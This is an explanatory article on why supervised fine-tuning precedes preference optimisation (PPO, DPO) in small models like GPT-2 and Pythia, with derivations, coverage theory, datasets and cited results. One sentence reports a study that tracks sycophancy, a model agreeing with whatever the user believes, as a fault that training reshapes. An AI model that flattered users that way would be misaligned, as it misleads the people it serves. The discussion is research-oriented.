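# Supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation in small open language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia

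## What the two stages are and what each one changes

After pretraining, a language model can take some text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A model at this stage, called a *base model*, continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

Developers usually train a base model further in two stages to make it summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. The first stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), uses prompts paired with good responses and raises the probability of those responses. The second, preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and shifts the model towards the better response and away from the worse. The classical method for the second stage is reinforcement learning with proximal policy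 optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, serves the same purpose without reinforcement learning and is much easier to run. Researchers often study the two stages on small models that anyone can download, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI.

### One Reddit post and five summaries

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) took Pythia models through both stages on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. They print what each version of the 1-billion-parameter model produced for the same post. The poster is 22, has been with a girlfriend for five years, and has fallen for a friend who doesn't know. The girlfriend has got the poster to admit this, the couple are spending a week apart, and the poster wants the feelings to go away. The prompt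 ends with "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which Reddit users put before a summary.

| Source of the summary | What it looks like | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repeats the title, answers it like an advice column, circles around "not a good fit for you", breaks off mid-sentence | −6.72 |
| After SFT | One sentence: feelings for a friend, no idea how to get rid of them | −3.42 |
| The poster's own summary | Four fragments, starting "long relationship; fell in love with an other person" | −1.66 |
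| After SFT and DPO | Five short sentences: the new feelings, the girlfriend's questions, what she now knows, the wish to be rid of it all, "What do I do?" | 1.35 |
| After SFT and PPO | Telegram style: five years with "GF", feelings for someone else, love for the girlfriend, "Completely lost" | 2.87 |

These scores are for a single example, and the judge that produced them is a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia that Huang and colleagues trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. It agreed with the human label on about 69% of validation pairs, so a single score deserves little trust. It also learned from the same human comparisons used in training the DPO and PPO models, which biases its scores in their favour. The base model's −6.72 is even less reliable, because the judge's score is valid only at the marker that ends a text, and the base model had not produced that marker when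 sampling stopped. (The printed DPO summary lacks it too, although Huang and colleagues report that their DPO models do end summaries with it.) The four models rank in the same order on another post, about a quarrel over a loud television, but there the poster's own summary scores about the same as the PPO model's, at 1.34 against 1.33.

Some of the difference is visible in the outputs themselves. The base model does not summarise. After SFT, the model writes a summary and stops, but the summary leaves out the girlfriend and therefore most of the problem. The summaries from both preference-trained models include her.

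Huang and colleagues also checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the tuned models' outputs. The base model ranked most of them first. The exceptions cluster at the opening of the summary and at its end, where the tuned models stop and the base model would continue. They infer that the ability to summarise "arguably" comes mostly from pretraining. That seems right for this task, but the check ranks each token given the tuned model's own preceding words, so a changed opening can redirect a whole summary while every later token still counts as unchanged.

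### The supervised stage

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of n tokens, and π is the *policy*, meaning the model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has 20 tokens, each with probability one half, its log-probability is about −13.9, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in a million. Every further token lowers the sum, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

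SFT needs *demonstrations*: prompts with a response worth imitating. Its loss is the negative of the sum above, which training pushes down:

SFT loss = − log π(y | x), averaged over the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on demonstrations. If the loss includes the marker at the end of each demonstration, the model also learns to end its responses.

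The SFT loss cannot express everything a developer cares about. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argues that it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. The loss also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including careless ones. Because no response in the data is labelled as worse, SFT has no direct way to make a bad response less likely.

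### The preference stage

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores. Comparisons are also noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

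To get from such choices to a training signal, researchers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the chance that a person picks one response over another depends on the two scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two summaries' scores, it gives the probability that a labeller would pick the higher-scoring one: 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of one point, and 95% for a lead of three. In the table above, the PPO summary leads the DPO summary by 1.52 points, so the formula predicts that a labeller would pick it 82% of the time. Nobody has observed this rate, and Huang and colleagues found their reward models imperfectly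 calibrated. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score changes no probability. Researchers can therefore put the zero anywhere, and Huang and colleagues put it at the average human summary.

A *reward model* estimates these scores. It is a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number, and its loss on each pair is

reward-model loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

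One could now train the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highest. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only for the kind of response it met in training, and a policy that chases its score will wander off into text of another kind. So the policy stays tied to a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The tie is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were unlikely under the reference. The policy's goal becomes

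maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily the policy is penalised for departing from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference loses 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

The classical pipeline puts these pieces in a fixed order:

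1. Fine-tune the base model on demonstrations.
2. Sample responses, largely from the SFT model, ask people to compare them, and train a reward model that starts from the SFT model's weights.
3. Start the policy from the SFT model too, and improve it with PPO. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely in small, limited steps, with the KL penalty in force.

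PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model, and often a value model that estimates the final score of a half-written response. DPO leaves the supervised step alone and replaces both the training of the reward model and the PPO run with one loss on the stored pairs:

DPO loss = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

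The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, called the *implicit reward*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO optimises. At the first training step, the policy and reference are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

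DPO removes the need for sampling during training, but it still requires preference pairs and a reference model. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected response falls by more.

### How the order settled

In the earliest of these experiments, SFT before preference training was one option among several, though it now looks like the natural order. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and asked labellers to pick the best of four candidates rather than the better of two. Before training the model to continue fiction in a cheerful or vivid style, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned it on a corpus of books. For summarisation, their main runs started reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, with a supervised start as a variant.

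On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model without the supervised start to the SFT variant 80% of the time. But the preferred model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, compared with 6% for the SFT variant, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did help keep summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 summaries accurate for the copying model and 11 of 30 for the SFT variant. The labellers' preference is therefore poor evidence against SFT, and it is also a reason for caution about what labellers reward.

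A year later Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, made SFT the fixed starting point. Their supervised model generated the initial summaries for people to compare, provided the starting weights for both the reward model and the policy, and served as the reference in the KL penalty. The supervised stage is hard to leave out when so many later steps depend on its model.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarisation to a wide range of instructions and used it to train InstructGPT from GPT-3. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparison pairs per prompt.

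The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used context distillation instead of a supervised stage on demonstrations (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). This method, which they liken to simple prompting, trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt preceded every conversation. Their dataset therefore came without demonstrations, and anyone wanting to train an SFT model for it has had to find a substitute. Rafailov and colleagues dropped the reward model and PPO but kept the supervised stage, fine-tuning on the chosen response in each pair. They called this Preferred-FT, though *SFT on chosen responses* is a plainer term.

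### Three tasks that recur

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks that recur in small-model studies. The tasks differ considerably in what counts as a demonstration and in who decides which response is better.

In the film review task, the prompt is the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review, and the policy has to continue it in a positive tone. The demonstrations are real reviews from the training split, so SFT teaches the model to write like a reviewer, and the preference stage makes its reviews more positive. Rafailov and colleagues had their fine-tuned GPT-2-large write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked them without human labels, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. In an invented example, a pair for the opening "The acting in this" might contrast "is a joy throughout" with "is wooden throughout". Because the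 classifier is the true reward by definition, one can measure exactly how much reward a method gains for a given KL divergence. However, "positive" is a very narrow definition of a good response.

**Reddit summaries.** The prompt contains the forum's name, the title and the post, and ends with "TL;DR:". The demonstration is the summary that the poster wrote, such as the four fragments in the table above. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169 and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A pair consists of two summaries of one post and a paid labeller's choice between them. The summaries come from various models and sometimes from the poster. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in their release, while Huang and colleagues count 92,858 training examples in the preference data they used, so a study should state which copy it trained on.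 In Pythia's tokens, the longest demonstration is 53 tokens and the longest summary in the pairs is 169, so the preference stage can include longer summaries than any used in SFT.

**The helpful and harmless dialogues**, often called Anthropic HH, are conversations that Bai and colleagues collected. Rafailov and colleagues used a version with 170,000 dialogues. Each prompt is a person's message, or a conversation that ends with one, and is followed by a pair of replies from a language model. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better reply at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, so that the conversations grew worse and exposed bad behaviour. Preference training needs the opposite label for the harmless part, and the later Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the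 label as marking the more helpful or more harmless response.

"Chosen" in this dataset means the better of two replies, and both may be weak. Rafailov and colleagues print an example in which the user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the chosen reply, the assistant begins "Oh, I'm not sure if I can actually write an essay" and then asks what the essay should cover. SFT on chosen responses trains the model to imitate replies like that one.

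### Current use

Developers of small open models still use this order, with DPO in place of the reward model and PPO. One example is SmolLM2, a family of open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters that Hugging Face described in a 2025 technical report. Its developers first ran SFT on SmolTalk, a collection of instructions and conversations they assembled for this purpose. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of competing responses rated by GPT-4, whereas Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors to label responses.

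## Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

The DPO loss needs a reference model, which could be a base model rather than an SFT model. The reasons for running SFT first come from what the preference stage does to its reference model, which a short derivation shows exactly.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt x and suppose for now that the reward r is known. Written as sums over all possible responses y, the KL-penalised goal is

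maximise Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation and leaves the best policy unchanged:

minimise Σ π(y | x) ( log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β )

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of a single fraction, with π(y | x) on top and π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The lower part is almost a probability distribution over responses. It only fails to sum to 1, and dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that:

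Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has a minimum of zero, reached only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π*, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

Z(x) makes this formula hard to use directly, because it is a sum over every response the model could write. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different responses of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the formula for the reward instead:

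r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Two responses to the same prompt share the term β log Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( β log [π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The optimal policy π* is still unknown, so DPO replaces it with the trainable policy π and adjusts the weights of π to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss from the previous section.

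Rafailov and colleagues also prove that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that equals it apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the change of variables loses no generality. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. A language model's softmax output gives every token some probability, so base models and SFT models both meet the second condition.

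The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the implicit reward is accurate for every possible response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call that condition unrealistic. Training on pairs can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average, over responses like those in the data. Much of the case for SFT comes from the fact that the implicit reward may be inaccurate for other responses.

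### The optimum reweights the reference model

π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as updating a belief, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The paper also shows that without the KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. The reference model keeps the policy fluent and varied, and it largely determines how often the policy attempts the task.

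An invented example shows how much this matters. The prompt is a Reddit post to summarise, and β is 0.5. The model can write a good summary, a poor summary or off-task text, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The base model hardly ever summarises the post, while the SFT model usually does, though not very well.

| | Good summary | Poor summary | Off-task text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
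| Factor exp(reward/β) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Optimum with the base model as reference | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| SFT model | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Optimum with the SFT model as reference | 77% | 23% | 0.2% |

For the base model, multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.0074, 0.009 and 0.134. These sum to Z = 0.150, and dividing by Z gives the percentages in the table. Good summaries become 49 times as likely as before but are still rare. For the SFT model, they become 2.6 times as likely. The rewards and β are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the reference model.

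This argument depends on β. At β = 0.1 the factor for a good summary is about 22,000, and the optimal policy, with the same base model as reference, puts 99.96% of its probability on good summaries. So under the formula, preference optimisation can start from a base model if β is low enough. But a low β amplifies errors in the reward as well as the reward itself. If the learned reward of some bad response is too high by 0.5, that response becomes 2.7 times too likely, relative to the others, at β = 0.5 and 148 times too likely at β = 0.1. After SFT, the preference stage can reach a good policy with modest factors.

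Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that the two stages work differently. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) located the internal states associated with two faults, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and followed them through further training. SFT substantially moved and reshaped the regions where these states lie. Training on a reward mostly left the regions in place and changed how often the model entered them or how strongly they affected its output. This fits the formula, but only loosely, because the measurements concern internal geometry rather than the probabilities of responses, and neither fault has much to do with whether a model attempts a task.

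### What the pairs leave out

The table assumes that the reward of off-task text is known to be −1, but in practice nobody supplies that number. Both responses in a Reddit pair are summaries, and both replies in a helpful-and-harmless pair come from a language model acting as an assistant. A labeller almost never compares a summary with off-task text, such as a page of rambling advice.

Suppose the pairs contain only good and poor summaries. With enough pairs, we can infer from the labels that the two rewards differ by 1. The DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of good to poor summaries is 7.39 times what it was in the reference model, which gives a ratio of 0.82 starting from the base model and 3.4 starting from the SFT model. The loss does not depend on the probability of off-task text, so a policy that never writes off-task text has the same loss as one that writes it 99.9% of the time,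 provided their ratios of good to poor summaries are the same.

Which of these equally good solutions training reaches depends on how gradient descent changes the policy. In the simplest possible policy, each of the three kinds of output has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent then raises the score of good summaries, lowers that of poor ones by the same amount, and leaves the score of off-task text unchanged. Starting from the base model, this policy ends up producing 0.3% good summaries, 0.3% poor ones and 99.4% off-task text, so it summarises even less often than the base model. Starting from the SFT model, it ends up producing 74% good summaries, 22% poor ones and 5% off-task text. Both policies have learned the ranking in the pairs, but only the one that started from the SFT model is useful.

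A separate reward model has the same gap, because its score for off-task text depends on how it happens to generalise. If it scores off-task text as highly as a poor summary, the optimal policy produces 98% off-task text when the reference is the base model, and under 2% when the reference is the SFT model. If it scores off-task text as highly as a good summary, the figures are 99.8% and 11%. SFT does not correct the reward, but it reduces the effect of the error by making off-task text much less likely under the reference model.

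In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. This works only if the reference model already writes coherent, on-topic text. The supervised stage had trained the reference model on the same corpus of books from which the prompts, excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, were taken.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses one epoch of SFT on the chosen and rejected responses equally. Its method has to keep the labellers' choices secret, and SFT on only the chosen responses would reveal them. The stated rationale is that SFT before DPO serves to adapt the model to the context and format of the data, not to reinforce preferences. On this account, even a rejected summary is useful for SFT because it still demonstrates the format of a summary.

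In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example of the problem. A reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response zero, and the data consist of one pair that ranks the first above the second. Any policy that never produces the second response minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the first 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO cannot arrive at that policy, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives the third response any probability.

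The counter-example shows which policies the loss permits, but training may not produce one of them. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in the same experiment had similar errors, but PPO's penalty largely limited their effect. *3D-Properties* (2024) lists a related pattern among the known observations about DPO. Chosen and rejected responses both tend to become less likely during training (likelihood displacement), while tokens that appear in neither tend to become more likely.

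Whether such a gain does harm depends on how the model generalises, which limits the whole argument. Because a neural network does not score each response separately, training on one summary also changes the probability of similar summaries, and perhaps of off-task text. Song and colleagues simulated two cases. In the first, responses shared 16 numerical features, and the pairs covered 50 of 100 responses but not the best one. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses it trained on and raised that of the unseen best response, which is the desired result. In the second, each of 500 responses had its own score, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, whose rewards could be anything. A real language model resembles the first case more than the second, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will generalise from "this summary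 beats that one" to "write summaries".

A more direct remedy is to include off-task text in the pairs as rejected responses, so that it affects the loss. Even with perfect learning, this would only bring the base model to the results in the first table, where 89% of the output at β = 0.5 is still off-task.

### Pairs from another model

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a procedure that begins with the reference model, which generates two responses to each prompt. People label these responses, and then training starts. Most people who train a small model instead download pairs of responses that other models generated.

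The recommended reference model is the SFT model that produced the preference pairs. If that model isn't available, the recommendation is to fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it instead, to reduce the mismatch between the unknown model behind the data and the reference model in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues did this for dialogue, with Pythia-2.8B. In their summarisation run, too, the reference model wasn't the one that produced the pairs, which came from a different SFT model with similar training.

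SFT on chosen responses is an approximation with a known bias, because the unknown model wrote the rejected responses too. Suppose that model behaves like the SFT model in the table (30% good summaries, 65% poor, 5% off-task) and labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The shares among the chosen responses are then 40%, 57% and 2%. A model that fits these shares perfectly already leans towards what labellers like, and DPO then applies the preference again. Fitting chosen and rejected responses equally, as in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, would recover the original 30%, 65% and 5%. Song and colleagues similarly object to a theoretical analysis that assumes the reference model's responses are distributed like the preferred ones. They think it more realistic to assume that they are distributed like all the responses in the data.

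The bias may be useful in practice, since a reference model that leans towards good responses is a better starting point. But it complicates comparisons, because the "supervised" model has already learned some of the information in the preference data.

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the mismatch matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and then ran DPO on pairs from a safety dataset. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. When they added a round of SFT on the safe responses in the preference data before running DPO, the figure rose to 71.8%, and the helpfulness score also improved. They attribute the improvement to the smaller mismatch between model and data. That is plausible but not established, because fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly.

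They also closed the gap between model and data by changing the data. They had the fine-tuned model write new responses, labelled them with a reward model, ran DPO, and repeated the cycle. After one round 86.7% of responses were safe, and after two rounds 99.7%, but helpfulness stayed well below PPO's. PPO reached 99.5% safe responses even without the extra SFT, so matching model and data seems to help DPO much more, since DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. All these runs used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a 160-million-parameter Pythia.

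If the preference pairs consist of responses that the model would hardly ever write, it may learn little from them about the responses it does write. The derivation still holds, because the normaliser cancels for any two responses to the same prompt, whether or not they came from the reference model.

### Samples worth labelling

Preference optimisation needs pairs of responses to compare. When researchers collect their own pairs, they usually generate the responses with the model they are training, and many of a base model's responses are not useful for comparison.

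With the shares in the first table, most comparisons between base model responses would be wasted. Two responses to the same prompt would both be off-task 98% of the time, and only 18 pairs in a million would contain a good summary and a poor one. Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation. Among that many pairs, about one from this imaginary base model would contain a good summary and a poor one, compared with about 23,000 from the SFT model.

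Pairs from the base model would still have some use. Nearly 1,200 of the 60,000 would compare a summary of some kind with off-task text, a comparison the usual datasets lack. A model could therefore learn to summarise from preferences alone. But demonstrations teach this far more efficiently, because each one shows the model what to write, while a comparison shows only which of two attempts came closer.

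PPO faces the same shortage during training because it learns only from responses the policy itself generates. With batches of 512, the size Ziegler and colleagues used for summarisation, a policy starting from the base model would produce about one good summary every two batches. Starting from the SFT model, it would produce about 150 per batch. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the supervised start as a step that Ibarz and colleagues added to reinforcement learning from human feedback before anyone applied the method to language models. Their agent first imitated expert demonstrations, which made the later learning more efficient. SFT also makes learning more efficient here, because a policy that only sometimes produces a good response can still learn from a reward, but does so slowly.

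SFT also can't keep the samples representative for long, because the policy drifts away from the responses that the labellers saw. Ziegler and colleagues tried to counter this by collecting new comparisons throughout training. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on samples from the original model. On the simpler style tasks, collecting new comparisons made no difference.

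The shortage matters only if the project needs new samples from the model. Running DPO on an existing set of pairs doesn't, but PPO does, and so does generating new pairs from the model itself. A real base model may also do better than the imaginary one. Ziegler and colleagues were able to start reinforcement learning on summaries with GPT-2 without SFT, presumably because "TL;DR:" is a strong hint to a model trained on web text.

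### Coverage

These arguments concern what reinforcement learning researchers call *coverage*, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a policy might produce. Song and colleagues use coverage to prove a difference between offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of pairs, and online methods such as PPO, which draw new samples.

They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. *Global coverage* then requires some number C such that no policy whatsoever makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does:

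π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C, for every policy π, prompt x and response y

A policy could always give the reference model's least likely response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the table, C is therefore at least 1,000 for the base model and 20 for the SFT model.

Song and colleagues prove that if global coverage holds, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference model. They also prove that if global coverage fails, so that the reference model gives some response a probability of zero, there is no guarantee, because a policy can have a small ε and still score minus infinity on the KL-penalised objective.

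The proof of the second result needs only three responses, and the reference model covers two of them. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.05 too low for both covered responses. At β = 0.5, each gets about 90% of the probability it should have. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the missing 10% goes to the third response. Because the reference model never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite. At β = 0.1, the same error would move 39% to the third response. This counter-example works with a bounded, almost correct reward, whereas earlier ones, including that of Xu and colleagues, needed either labellers who always choose the same response from a given pair or a learned reward with very large errors.

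The minus infinity in this result comes from the KL penalty, and the third response could be perfectly good text. The proposition also shows only that such a policy exists among those that fit the data well, and a given training run may never find it. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so some finite C exists as long as responses have a maximum length, but it is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A single response with a probability of one in a million already requires a C of a million, and most strings of tokens are far less likely than that.

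A weaker condition is enough for online methods. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping or normalising them. They prove that the best policy under those scores has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most 2R/β. The reference model therefore has to cover only the policies within that limit, and the number that replaces C in the guarantee is never larger than C and may be much smaller. Online methods get this advantage because they apply the KL penalty to responses the policy currently generates, whereas DPO applies it only through the responses in the data. The weaker condition can still be demanding, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response enormously more likely. Song and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary.

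These theorems don't prove that SFT must come first. SFT makes good responses more likely by making others less likely, and global coverage depends on *all* responses. If SFT had pushed off-task text in the example down to 0.001%, C would be at least 100,000, a hundred times worse than for the base model. SFT improves coverage of the policy one hopes to end up with. The optimum in the table makes good summaries 49 times as likely as the base model does, but only 2.6 times as likely as the SFT model does. Some guarantees need only this kind of coverage, but they apply to a method that deliberately discounts uncertain rewards and requires too much computation for language models. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty alone is not enough for such a guarantee.

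They also tested a remedy, HyPO, on Pythia models with the Reddit summaries. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. DPO and HyPO both started from an SFT model and trained for one epoch. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the SFT model |
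|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the lower divergence, and the higher win rate suggests that some of DPO's drift was harmful. So using an SFT model as the reference does not by itself keep DPO close to it. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage may not explain everything PPO gains from its samples.

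### A practical rule with two premises

None of these theorems requires SFT. The formula for π* holds for any reference model that gives every response nonzero probability, and the coverage results depend on the reference model's probabilities, however it was trained. Methods that drop the reference model fall outside this derivation. Doing SFT first is a practical rule that rests on the empirical premises that the base model seldom does the task when prompted and that the preference pairs contain little information about what it does instead.

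Both premises are easy to check before training, by drawing a few hundred responses from the base model to count how many attempt the task, and by reading a sample of the rejected responses. The results probably differ between the usual tasks. A base model given the first words of a film review will often continue the review, so the preference stage has relevant responses to reweight from the start. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt when they used the base Pythia-2.8B as a baseline. Such a prompt can bring a base model closer to the task without training, but the model then needs the examples every time. The rule matters most when the base model would rarely produce the required format unprompted.

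## Choosing a small base model: GPT-2 and Pythia

A base model's pretraining text largely determines how often it attempts a task before any fine-tuning, so the choice of base model limits what a study of the two stages can find. GPT-2 and Pythia are weak by current standards, but researchers still use them because most sizes fit on one graphics card and because nobody deliberately trained them to follow instructions. Pythia also comes with a nearly complete record of its pretraining. Both families count as small only loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed size limit, with definitions ranging from under one billion parameters to ten billion.

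### The two families

| | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, 2019 | EleutherAI, 2023 |
| Parameters | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B; later also 14M and 31M |
| Training text | WebText: 40 GB of web pages, never released | The Pile: a public collection of English datasets |
| Tokens seen | Undisclosed | About 300 billion |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
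| Tokeniser | Byte-level, 50,257 tokens | Trained on the Pile |
| Public checkpoints per model | 1 | 154 |
| Licence | MIT or modified MIT | Apache 2.0 |

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built WebText by collecting pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users. The dataset has slightly over 8 million documents, none from links later than December 2017. They removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. OpenAI has published only a list of WebText's most common domains. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, the length and exact details of training are also undisclosed, so the number of tokens GPT-2 was trained on is not publicly known.

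Sources give different parameter counts for the same GPT-2 models. Radford and colleagues list 117M, 345M, 762M and 1,542M, while current model pages give 124M for the smallest and, as on Azure AI's *gpt2-large* page, 774M for the third. The newer figure for the smallest is right, because the layer counts and widths in the paper give 124 million. The licence labels also differ. Hugging Face's *gpt2* repository has the tag "mit", while Hugging Face lists a modified MIT licence for the 355M model.

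Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed the *Pythia* models for research rather than to be the best possible at each size. They trained eight sizes on the Pile and the same eight on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every run took 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. Every model within a set was trained on the same sequences in the same order. The Pile has about 334 billion tokens, so the standard models did not train on all of it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

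Until January 2023, Pythia models were named by parameter counts that left out some of the embedding parameters, so "Pythia 800M" and "Pythia 1.3B" in early work are today's 1B and 1.4B. On 31 March 2023, Biderman and colleagues replaced the first version of the models with retrained ones. They didn't expect the change to alter findings much, and their own analyses held up on the new models, but a replication should still record which version it used.

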